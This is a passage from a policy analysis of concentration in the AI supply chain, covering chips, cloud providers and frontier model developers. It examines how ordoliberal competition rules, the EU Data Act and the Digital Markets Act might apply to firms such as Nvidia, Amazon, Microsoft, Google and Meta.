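The three leaders contribute 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 to the index for 2026. SpaceX has 3 per cent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2 per cent each. With these and about a dozen firms near 1 per cent, the total is about 1,350, well below the American threshold. A year earlier the three leaders alone contributed 1,410. The Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40 per cent share, and no provider comes near that.

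The European cloud market is more concentrated than the global one. In 2025 Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European market and European providers about 15 per cent. Even if the three American companies had equal shares, they would add more than 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Synergy's figures also cover ordinary cloud services, such as storing files and running websites. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, because of the chips it designs itself. The 71 per cent is not a share of the rental market, since Meta uses most of its compute for its own products, but a developer looking for tens of thousands of chips has few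 suppliers to choose from.

Cloud customers seldom switch providers. Britain's competition authority, whose cloud inquiry ended in 2025, found that fewer than 1 per cent do so in a year. Customers who leave may pay fees to move their data out, and they lose discounts they earned by committing to spend a certain amount. The largest cost is usually rebuilding software that depends on one provider's databases and security systems.

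Changing clouds is easier for developers who rent chips to train models, because code that runs on Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centre can run on the same chips at CoreWeave with much less rewriting. CUDA therefore ties developers to Nvidia but helps them move between clouds. This has helped the "neoclouds", younger firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Tunguz finds that the neoclouds in turn depend on Nvidia's financial backing, and that neoclouds and AI laboratories together slipped from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales as it tightened its terms.

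### Frontier models

Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI in 2023, and that Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Counted as one supplier, the two companies contributed more than 4,700 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Data on revenue shares for 2026 are scarce. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models (those without open weights). Four firms with equal shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, and unequal shares would raise it.

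The technical lead has changed more than once. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and Anthropic ranked fourth. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best publicly available model on the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

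Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones by counting the days from when a proprietary model first reached a score to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Because no better open-weight model appeared, the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases fell in the same range, with Meta's Llama 3.1 trailing by 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 in 2025.

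Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on questions resembling those in public tests. These figures all understate the lead of laboratories that hold stronger models back from release.

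For many buyers, a model a few months old is good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that both open-weight and closed models can complete tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Closed models can also complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, a level that open-weight models reach about four months later. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its ranking for 1 September 2026 put closed models in the first four places and open-weight models in the next four.

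### Why large developers have an advantage

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, costs a great deal however many customers the developer has. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular application, costs less and is paid for once per application. Running the model costs little each time someone uses it. The average cost per use therefore falls as the number of users grows, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can correct a letter, plan a holiday and find errors in code, whereas a rival that serves only one trade has to recover all its training costs from that trade.

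They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and growth in such spending of about 3.1 times a year. If that trend had continued, a frontier model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion to train. This extrapolation leaves out failed and trial runs. The world's AI computing capacity has grown at a similar rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

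Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers a market can support. If customers pay the industry $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer spends $4 billion a year to stay at the frontier, ten developers can cover their costs. If that spending triples while the $40 billion only doubles, only six can. Korinek and Vipra think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, which Eucken thought the state would have to supervise. They add that nobody knows whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

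Running costs have become more important since 2024. Models now work on a task for hours, and the developer pays for the compute they use. A cost that rises with use gives the largest developer less of an advantage than a fixed cost does, although it can still negotiate better prices for chips and data centres.

Network effects, which made messaging services so hard to challenge, are weaker for chatbots, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Developers can learn from their users' conversations, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main reason models improve. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if each additional piece of data improves a model less than the one before. Habit favours the incumbent more clearly, since many people stay with the first assistant they try.

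A laboratory with better AI can also use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead, an advantage with no close parallel among older platforms. Google said in 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Raschka's figures do not show the gap between leaders and followers widening steadily, as it should if this feedback were already decisive, but they cannot include models that laboratories use only internally.

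Owning several layers can also benefit both companies and their customers. In the earlier example, a monopolist with unit costs of 20 faced demand of P = 100 − Q and charged 60. Suppose instead that a chip monopolist sells to a separate model monopolist whose only cost is the chips. The chip firm charges 60, the model firm adds its own margin and charges customers 80, and sales fall from 40 units to 20. If one company owned both businesses, the price would return to 60. Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips.

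An integrated company could deny its rivals something they need. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could withhold computing power from OpenAI while developing competing models. OpenAI has since found other suppliers. It now plans to buy chips from Google, another direct competitor, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

### Who pays if AI becomes a monopoly

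In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) ask what happens to a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. They treat AI as an imported input, much like oil, and let the seller set the price.

Their simpler model has two industries that sell at fixed world prices, and only one uses AI. Suppose insurers use AI and farms do not. Cheaper AI raises national income because the country imports AI and now pays less for it, but it helps some workers and hurts others. When AI first becomes affordable, it replaces insurance clerks. The insurers' remaining staff are mostly highly skilled, and the clerks' wages fall as they look for work elsewhere. At this point a higher price for AI would help the clerks, because insurers would need more of them.

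If AI becomes much cheaper, it may replace the skilled staff too. Less skilled workers then make up a larger part of the insurers' remaining wage bill than of the farms', so their wages depend on how much business the insurers do. If the monopolist then raises its price, the insurers shrink and those wages fall again. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because the workers lose when cheap AI arrives and again when it becomes expensive. This happens only if the mix of workers reverses in this way. Otherwise, a higher price protects the workers whom AI displaced.

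In their main model, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms may enter. The monopolist charges firms a usage fee, which raises the cost of each unit and so the price to customers, and an access fee that doesn't depend on sales. The access fee reduces the number of firms, which equals S / (σ × (F + φ)), where S is what customers spend on the industry, σ measures how readily they switch between products, F is a firm's licence cost and φ is the access fee. With S = 1,000, σ = 5 and F = 10, the industry has 20 firms if access is free. An access fee of 10 cuts the number of firms to 10, which leaves customers with half as many products to choose from.

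A firm will buy AI only if it costs no more than the workers it replaces, so the wages those workers could earn elsewhere limit what an AI monopolist can charge. Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges up to this limit through a price per unit and a separate fee, and that if a regulator caps one, the monopolist recovers the money through the other. A monopoly office that fixed only the price per unit, as Eucken proposed, would therefore leave the monopolist free to raise the other fee. Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both and helping displaced workers into productive jobs.

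This theoretical result assumes that the profits leave the country, which fits most of Europe better than the United States. It also assumes a single seller, but no developer can charge the fees in the theoretical model as long as buyers can switch to an open-weight AI model a few months behind the leader.

### How long will the leaders stay ahead?

Falling prices may not mean that competition will last. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4 output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought developers were barely covering their running costs. They also point out that many digital platform markets went through years of losses and fierce competition before one or a few survivors raised their profits. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects consolidation among the newer cloud companies too.

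Open-weight models are stronger evidence against a lasting monopoly, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. Meta and the French company Mistral led in 2023, but on the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), Chinese companies published every key release from February to August 2026. If those companies stop publishing, open-weight models will limit prices less, since an old model becomes a poorer substitute each month. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also still needs chips and a data centre, so open weights spread power among model developers but not among chipmakers or cloud providers.

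Nvidia's lead looks more durable, though rivals have begun to reduce it. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that its dominance is extending from training models to running them, where rivals had hoped to do better. But about 150 companies are designing AI chips. Oracle has become the first major cloud company besides Google to offer Google's chips, and Anthropic has tied about $400 billion of its compute commitments to those chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes customers moving to AMD even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. More than half of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, also comes from large cloud and internet companies that are building their own chips.

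Chips are still the most concentrated layer by a wide margin. Nvidia's share alone adds at least 3,600 to the index, against about 1,350 for the entire cloud market, and the manufacturing that every chip designer depends on is even closer to a monopoly. Models fall in between, since few firms compete at the frontier but the leader changes and cheaper substitutes arrive within months. Because Nvidia's strongest challengers are Google and Amazon, its share could fall while the same few companies come to control more of the supply chain.

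## What would ordoliberal rules require of chip makers and cloud providers?

Eucken would have looked first at what keeps customers from leaving a powerful supplier and newcomers from entering its market, and then at its price. For compute, the main obstacles are the cost of moving data and software, the terms on which suppliers allocate scarce chips, and acquisitions of smaller firms.

### Leaving a cloud provider

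Under the principle of open markets, an ordoliberal would object to any fee or contract term that locks in customers without reflecting a real cost. The EU made part of this idea law in the Data Act of 2023, whose rules on switching providers began to apply in September 2025. Cloud customers can leave with at most two months' notice. The provider must help move their data and software, normally within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that a faster move is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge for this help, including data transfer, but only at cost. After that date, it may not charge.

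Kirkwood (2025), in *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act*, notes that the major providers have already cut their switching fees in response. But these fees are usually a small part of the cost of leaving. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on cloud services and could save $300,000 of that by moving to a rival that charges 15 per cent less. Moving its 500 terabytes of data costs $40,000, at 8 cents a gigabyte. Rebuilding its software costs $900,000, and the penalty for ending a long-term contract early is $260,000. The move costs $1.2 million in total and takes four years to pay for itself. Abolishing the data transfer fee would shorten that by less than two months.

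The Data Act does little about the two larger costs of switching cloud providers. Its definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties. Firms that rent out basic computing power must take reasonable steps to help a customer get comparable results from a new provider. Firms that sell databases and other ready-made services only have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a standard format, so customers still have to rebuild whatever depended on the old product.

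AI developers also often train a model in one cloud and run it in another, and pay to move data between them every month. The Data Act still allows providers to charge for these transfers at cost after January 2027.

Eucken would have approved of the Act's form, since its rules apply to cloud providers in general and no official picks the firms. He might have preferred to keep the cost-based fee, because banning it makes customers who stay pay for those who leave. However, a ban is easier to enforce, since officials do not have to rely on the provider's own estimate of its costs.

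No comparable law helps a customer to leave Nvidia, whose CUDA software ties programs to its chips. Nvidia's licence terms also forbid users to translate certain output of its programming tools to run on other companies' chips. Ordoliberal rules could void that clause without making Nvidia share any code, because under them freedom of contract does not cover terms that close a market. Making Nvidia share its libraries would be a much larger step. The Android Auto judgment limits a dominant firm's right to refuse access to a platform it built for others, but Nvidia built CUDA for programmers, not rival chip designers, so it is unclear whether the judgment would help AMD. Eucken proposed that patent holders license every serious applicant at a reasonable fee. Applying that rule to CUDA would help AMD, but an official would have to decide what two decades of Nvidia's engineering are worth.

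### Who gets scarce chips

In a shortage, the supplier's choice of customers can matter more than its price. Suppose a chip designer can deliver 100,000 chips a quarter and charges $30,000 each, but customers want 150,000 at that price. The designer has to decide who goes without, and a cloud company that fears being left out may hesitate to order from AMD or complain to a competition authority. If customers would want exactly 100,000 chips at $36,000, charging that price would earn the designer $600 million more each quarter, but customers would no longer depend on its goodwill to get chips.

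Eucken's as-if standard required a price that balances supply and demand, so in a shortage his monopoly office might have to let a monopolist raise its price, which few politicians would want to defend. The office could instead tell the chip designer to fill the same share of every order, for example two-thirds, but buyers would learn to inflate their orders, and a company that needed 3,000 chips would ask for 4,500. Filling the oldest orders first avoids this problem but favours the large cloud companies, which can commit money earliest.

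A dominant chip designer could also reward customers who buy only its chips with earlier delivery instead of a discount. The effect would resemble that of Hoffmann-La Roche's vitamin rebates, which the Court of Justice condemned in 1979. An ordoliberal would ban this reward for exclusivity but could allow long-term orders, because a designer has to reserve factory capacity far in advance and takes less risk if its customers have committed to buy.

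The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for years. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the department is examining whether Nvidia pressured customers when selling them chips, as well as Nvidia's agreements with other companies and its stakes in them. Nvidia part-owns some of its customers, including the cloud company CoreWeave, so it could profit from both the chip sales and its stakes by supplying them first. French officials are also investigating Nvidia.

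Among cloud providers, the disputed practice is bundling. Kirkwood cites ARTICLE 19, a civil liberties group, which complains that the largest providers combine cloud services with their popular software at prices that independent providers cannot match. Companies that already hold Windows Server licences, for example, can usually run the software more cheaply on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, than on Amazon's or Google's. Bork would count today's lower price in the discount's favour, while Hoppmann would ask whether customers can still choose their cloud on its merits. A simple general rule would require Microsoft to charge the same for a licence wherever the software runs, though Microsoft could comply by raising the price on Azure.

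### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

The DMA has always listed cloud computing among its core platform services, but for years no company was designated a gatekeeper for its cloud service. Bloomberg, quoted by Kirkwood, explained that this was because cloud providers sell largely through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. If a hospital runs its booking system on Azure, it is not obvious whether its patients count as Azure users.

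The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced three inquiries on 18 November 2025. Two examined whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) even though they miss its thresholds. The third examines whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, joined the investigating team, having already been looking at limited switching options and unclear contract terms in the cloud sector.

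On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that their cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains that the two services are the largest in the EU and have held leading positions for many years. Their capacity and investment also seem to have outpaced their competitors', and their customers find it costly to leave.

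The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A company that wants a particular AI model often buys it through a cloud provider because the provider already handles its security and billing, and the company's data and new software tend to follow. The Commission thinks AWS and Azure keep much of the extra demand that AI creates, so it treats their ties to model developers as a source of power over cloud customers. The announcement contains no figures for this. The argument is also weaker for models that several clouds offer, such as Anthropic's, which are available from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

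Both companies objected. Amazon told Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*, that the Data Act already regulates the cloud, and that a second layer of rules would make Europe less competitive and deter investors. Amazon is only partly right about the overlap. One of the DMA's duties forbids disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, which could limit the early termination penalties that the Data Act does not restrict. Another stops a gatekeeper from making customers sign up for one core service to use another. But a discount for using two services together is not a requirement to do so, so designation may not affect Microsoft's licence prices.

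Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. Google's share of the worldwide cloud market rose over the past year, and its customers face many of the same obstacles to leaving, so an ordoliberal would want a good reason for treating Google differently. The Commission's best answer is that the DMA requires an entrenched position, and Google is still the challenger. This answer is consistent, but it means the Commission would not act until Google is as hard to leave as the other two providers.

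Christophe Carugati, a competition expert whom Kirkwood quotes, objects that the DMA is turning into a political tool for building up European industry. The Commission's references to "tech sovereignty" give his objection some support.

The Commission missed the expected November date for designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision had been drafted but its timing could slip. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had not yet designated either service, though two unnamed sources expected it to designate both. If it does so before the end of the year, Amazon and Microsoft will have until about mid-2027 to comply.

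The third inquiry will finish at about the same time. The European Commission's *Roundtables* (2026) invited experts to discuss interoperability, financial conditions and contract terms on 1 July 2026, and a final report is due by May 2027. The Commission may then propose changes to the duties that Amazon and Microsoft have just spent months preparing for. Eucken's principle of constancy would favour settling the rules first, but cloud customers would then wait even longer.

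### Nvidia's purchases

Eucken wanted the state to act before economic power forms, and merger control allows this. But whether a deal needs EU approval depends mostly on turnover, and promising young firms may have very little. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares a pool of graphics chips among many users so that fewer sit idle, didn't need EU approval because Run:ai's sales were too small. Italy's competition authority can call in some deals below its own thresholds. In 2024 it called in this one and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions that December. The Commission thought that Nvidia was probably dominant in graphics chips for data centres, but that customers had enough alternatives to Run:ai's software.

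Nvidia completed the purchase but went to court, arguing that the Commission should not have accepted the case. In a case involving the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the Court of Justice had ruled in September 2024 that the Commission may not accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal itself. Italy had such a power, but Nvidia disputes that being able to pick out small deals after the fact is enough. The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

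Ordoliberals have reasons to support either side. If the Commission loses, a dominant firm could buy a rival that does not yet have sizeable sales, the "killer zone" problem that Küsters and Oakes describe. If it wins, firms cannot be sure which small deals officials will call in, which conflicts with constancy. Since 2017, Germany has avoided much of this conflict by requiring companies to notify a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany, even if it earns little there. A price threshold misses cheap purchases and catches many harmless ones, but firms know it in advance.

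Nvidia's next purchase, Hugging Face, is far larger. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models and data. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. The EU's main test for reviewing a merger requires at least two of the companies to have an EU turnover above €250 million each, which is more than Hugging Face earns worldwide. The alternative test requires €100 million each and sizeable sales in several countries, so it could apply only if Hugging Face earned most of its revenue in Europe. European officials will therefore probably depend on national powers and referrals, and the Run:ai judgment could decide how useful those are.

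The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan's summary of a Reuters report. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Buying Hugging Face does not add to Nvidia's share of chip sales. Nvidia also has a reason to keep the site attractive to everyone, because demand for chips grows as more people run open-weight models. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the purchase as a bet on open-source AI at a time when Nvidia's largest customers are becoming its competitors.

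But Nvidia could favour its chips without excluding anyone. It could release each new model first in a version tuned for its chips, or make its chips the default setting. In the Android case the Court of Justice accepted that people tend to stay with whatever a device already has, and programmers in a hurry may do the same. Nvidia might also learn from the site's traffic which models rival chip makers' customers use, much as Roche learned of its rivals' offers.

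Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all models, clouds and computing platforms. An authority could make his promise a binding condition of approval, but it would then have to supervise the design of Hugging Face's website for years. Prohibiting the purchase would require no ongoing supervision. Eucken preferred prevention to supervision and would probably have prohibited the purchase, while Mestmäcker would have insisted on evidence of its effects first.

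A ban on purchases also gives companies a reason to structure their deals differently. In a $20 billion agreement with the chip company Groq, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its top executives without buying the company. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this form to avoid a merger review. For an ordoliberal, the form of the deal should not matter, because Groq is a weaker competitor either way.

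### Break-up, separation or equal access

If customers still cannot go elsewhere after these measures, authorities have three stronger remedies.

| Remedy | What it does | What officials must keep checking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Divides a dominant firm into competing ones | Little, once the firms are independent | May destroy the benefits of size or joint design |
| Separation | Bars a cloud provider from owning model developers | Whether the two sides stay apart | A second profit margin, and less money for developers |
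| Equal access | Makes the firm serve rivals on the same terms as itself | Prices, delivery dates and quality, indefinitely | Close ties between the firm and its supervisors |

Separation matters most when a supplier also competes with its customers. Suppose a cloud provider with its own AI model earns $100 million a year by renting chips to a rival developer. If it stops, and the rival cannot find chips elsewhere, some of the rival's customers will switch to the provider's model and bring in $120 million, so the provider gains $20 million by refusing. But if the rival can rent the same chips from another cloud, few of its customers will leave, and refusing costs the provider nearly $100 million. Making it easier to switch between clouds therefore protects developers without an order requiring providers to supply them, as long as other clouds have chips to spare.

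In a shortage, cloud providers may not supply a rival AI developer. A provider with no model of its own has nothing to gain by refusing, but one that owns a model gains $20 million if the rival fails. An equal-access order doesn't remove that gain, so the provider can still look for less visible ways to make the rival fail, such as late deliveries or older chips.

British telecoms offers evidence of this problem. From 2006 the former monopolist BT ran its local network through a division called Openreach, which had to offer rivals the same products, prices and delivery times as BT's own retail business. Competition in broadband grew. But in 2016 the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that BT could still favour itself when deciding where to invest. The next year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company. Equal access worked reasonably well for the day-to-day service that officials could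 measure, and less well for long-term plans. In AI, such plans include where to build the next data centre and which developer it will serve.

China has imposed an equal-access condition on Nvidia. Its regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and did not force them to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025 the regulators accused Nvidia of breaking the merger conditions, during trade talks with the United States and after American export controls had restricted what Nvidia could sell in China. Whatever the merits of the accusation, its timing shows how a government can use a supply duty as leverage in trade talks. Eucken's monopoly office was meant to be independent enough to prevent this.

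Eucken's sequence puts break-up first among the three remedies, but only for a monopolist in a market that several firms could supply. Chip design is such a market, since AMD, Google and Amazon all design capable AI chips. Splitting Nvidia into two chip companies would be difficult, because its value lies in engineers and designs that do not divide as neatly as coal mines. Separating CUDA from the chip business is more promising, because an independent software company would earn more by supporting every maker's chips than by supporting only Nvidia's.

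There are good arguments against breaking up Nvidia now. It designs its chips and libraries together, and customers would probably lose some performance if it stopped. AMD and Google are gaining customers anyway, so Röpke in his later years would have waited. In practice, a break-up also depends on the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

The most advanced chip manufacturing is closer to Eucken's unavoidable monopoly, which he would accept supervising. His pricing rule would fit badly because factories and research have enormous fixed costs. Requiring equal treatment of customers is more realistic. TSMC and ASML have less reason than a cloud provider to resist this requirement. TSMC sells no chips of its own design and ASML makes no chips, so neither gains when one of its customers loses to another. The most concentrated part of the supply chain may therefore need less supervision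 than its market shares suggest, except over price.

Under Eucken's sequence, cloud computing does not yet call for any of the three remedies, because no provider is close to a monopoly and newcomers such as CoreWeave have grown quickly. Eucken would have enforced the rules on switching, banned exclusive terms and kept the monopoly office ready. *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, argues, however, that Amazon and Microsoft already lock in customers, shut out competitors and extract rents from European businesses and governments. It welcomes the DMA designations, but the DMA's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Designation would therefore not give a model developer the right to rent scarce chips on the same terms as the cloud provider's own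 laboratory. Authorities also do not routinely see who gets which chips, and when. A duty to report this would be a modest first step, and would show whether providers are delaying rivals often enough to justify separating clouds from model developers.

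## What would ordoliberal rules require of the firms that build frontier models?

The lead in frontier models has changed hands several times, and developers have won it mainly by building better models, not by fixing prices or buying up rivals. An ordoliberal would therefore find little to punish, but would have a harder time deciding which rules should already be in place if one developer becomes as difficult for customers to leave as Nvidia.

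### Two ordoliberal proposals

Manuel Wörsdörfer has made the broadest attempt to apply ordoliberalism to AI, in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023). He argues that governments rely too much on voluntary codes written by the firms themselves. He derives nine principles from ordoliberal writings, including privacy, harm prevention, non-discrimination and accountability, and wants them to form a "digital bill of rights". Governments would enforce it through AI legislation and a stricter competition policy.

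His merger rule is the most precise part. Authorities would presume a merger unlawful if it could make a market more concentrated, and the companies would have to prove otherwise. They would also re-examine old mergers and undo harmful ones. This is close to the founders' wish to act early, but it would do little about model developers, who have grown mainly by investing.

Wörsdörfer also wants platforms to treat all firms alike, just as net neutrality rules stop internet providers from favouring some websites. How this would apply to a model is unclear, because a search engine can rank two shops by the same criteria, but a chatbot that recommends one shop has to leave the other out. He leaves concrete guidance for developers to later work.

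Many of his nine principles would suit almost any school of thought, and he fills them in largely from existing surveys of AI ethics guidelines. He also says ordoliberals want workers to take part in management decisions about AI tools, but Eucken thought worker participation in management had not helped in the coal syndicate. The principles in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023), such as open markets, liability and limits on lobbying for privileges, are much closer to Eucken's own.

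In *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), Anselm Küsters has a narrower worry, that a few language models will become gatekeepers of information. A search engine lists pages and lets people choose, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, having already picked the sources and the wording. Küsters, a co-author of *Taming Giants*, works at the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank in Freiburg and Berlin.

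Küsters's argument has four steps. Users' data improve a leading model, which attracts more users. The model then shapes what those users want, so their choices no longer constrain its owner. Authorities miss this influence because they measure prices and market shares. Finally, the developer's private decisions about filters and values start to work like a constitution that nobody voted for. Küsters compares this to the self-created law that Großmann-Doerth attacked in 1933.

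Küsters cites good evidence that models can persuade people. In one experiment, people who debated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their minds more readily than people who debated humans paid to succeed, whether the model argued for a right or a wrong answer. In other experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the slant.

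These experiments do not show that one company will persuade everybody in the same direction, which depends on how many models people use and how easily they can switch. The first step of the argument is also doubtful, since Korinek and Vipra do not think user data are the main reason models improve. Küsters concedes that models are becoming interchangeable, so ordinary rules against bundling may work better than he had expected. One of his own examples supports this, since open weights let users of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 escape the company's filter. The model gave a vague answer about Taiwan's status in DeepSeek's app but a nuanced one when run on a laptop.

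Küsters wants the DMA to recognise gatekeepers at the model layer, and wants independent researchers to have the data they need. He also suggests that citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, should select the values to which developers tune their models. He does not say how large a model would have to be to be covered, or whether an assembly's choice would bind every developer. If it did, all models would share one outlook, and users would lose the variety that he wants to protect. Böhm would have spread the power over more firms instead. Eucken accepted supervision where competition was impossible, so an assembly makes more sense for a single model that nobody can avoid.

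### A developer that is large in AI alone

The DMA does not list AI models among its ten kinds of service. In the consultation for the 2026 review, many respondents wanted the law extended to AI, and some asked for a new category covering models and chatbots. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, called the sector competitive and urged caution. The European Commission decided not to amend the law, but it will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list, and whether to open an investigation into adding a category.

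The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that books a train through another company's app probably fits this definition, but one that only drafts a letter may not. Selling software companies access to a model fits even less well, because the developer may never deal with the people who use those companies' products.

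The size thresholds also cause delay. To qualify on size, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for three years running, so an assistant that first reached that number in 2025 could not qualify until the end of 2027. The European Commission rejected requests to shorten this period. By April 2026 no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. The Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation. It can also impose a limited set of duties on a firm that will foreseeably become entrenched, but it has never done so.

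Google, Microsoft and Meta are already gatekeepers, so the duties cover AI that they build into services such as search or Windows. Microsoft, for example, now lets users assign the Copilot key to a rival assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such duties, no matter how many people use their models.

This difference can be defended, because Google can use its hold on phones to promote its assistant, while OpenAI had to win its users one by one. Rules that bind only the older giants give newcomers a chance. But such rules depend on what a company owned before it entered AI, not on whether anyone can do without its model. Article 102 still applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if one of them becomes dominant and abuses its position, and the DMA was meant to avoid waiting for that to happen.

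### Phones and messages

Google and Meta control two important routes AI developers use to reach users. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify Google's duties under the DMA, and on 16 July it issued binding decisions in both. The first is meant to give rival AI services the same access to Android features as Google's own services, such as Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). BTW Media's *EU forces Google open Android AI search data* lists voice activation and actions across apps among the 11 features, and reports that most of the changes must arrive with Android 18 by 1 August 2027.

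An assistant that can act inside other apps could leak a person's messages, so Google has good reason to control what it allows. But Google is also judging the risks posed by its own competitors. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* finds that the final decision lets Google keep some of the control that the April draft would have taken away, and suggests that the Commission has become more flexible about what Google may do to protect the system's integrity.

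The other decision requires Google to share anonymised records of what people search for, which results they see and which they click. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the companies that may receive these records include providers of AI chatbots with search functions. Recipients may use the data only to improve search services, and Google need not share its algorithms. Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026) reports that sharing starts in January 2027 under a fair pricing formula.

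This is close to Eucken's plan for compulsory patent licences. The formula matters because hardly any rivals had accepted Google's earlier licence offer. The limit on use will be hard to enforce, since a chatbot may use the same model to search the web and to write an essay.

Meta went further than Google and excluded its rivals. In October 2025 it announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that barred general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, which would leave Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta that December to suspend the ban while it investigated, and Meta let rivals keep serving Italian numbers. The Commission opened its own case the same month.

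Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for them to sustain, and on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access until it finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Chan (2026) reports that Meta will appeal and has called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

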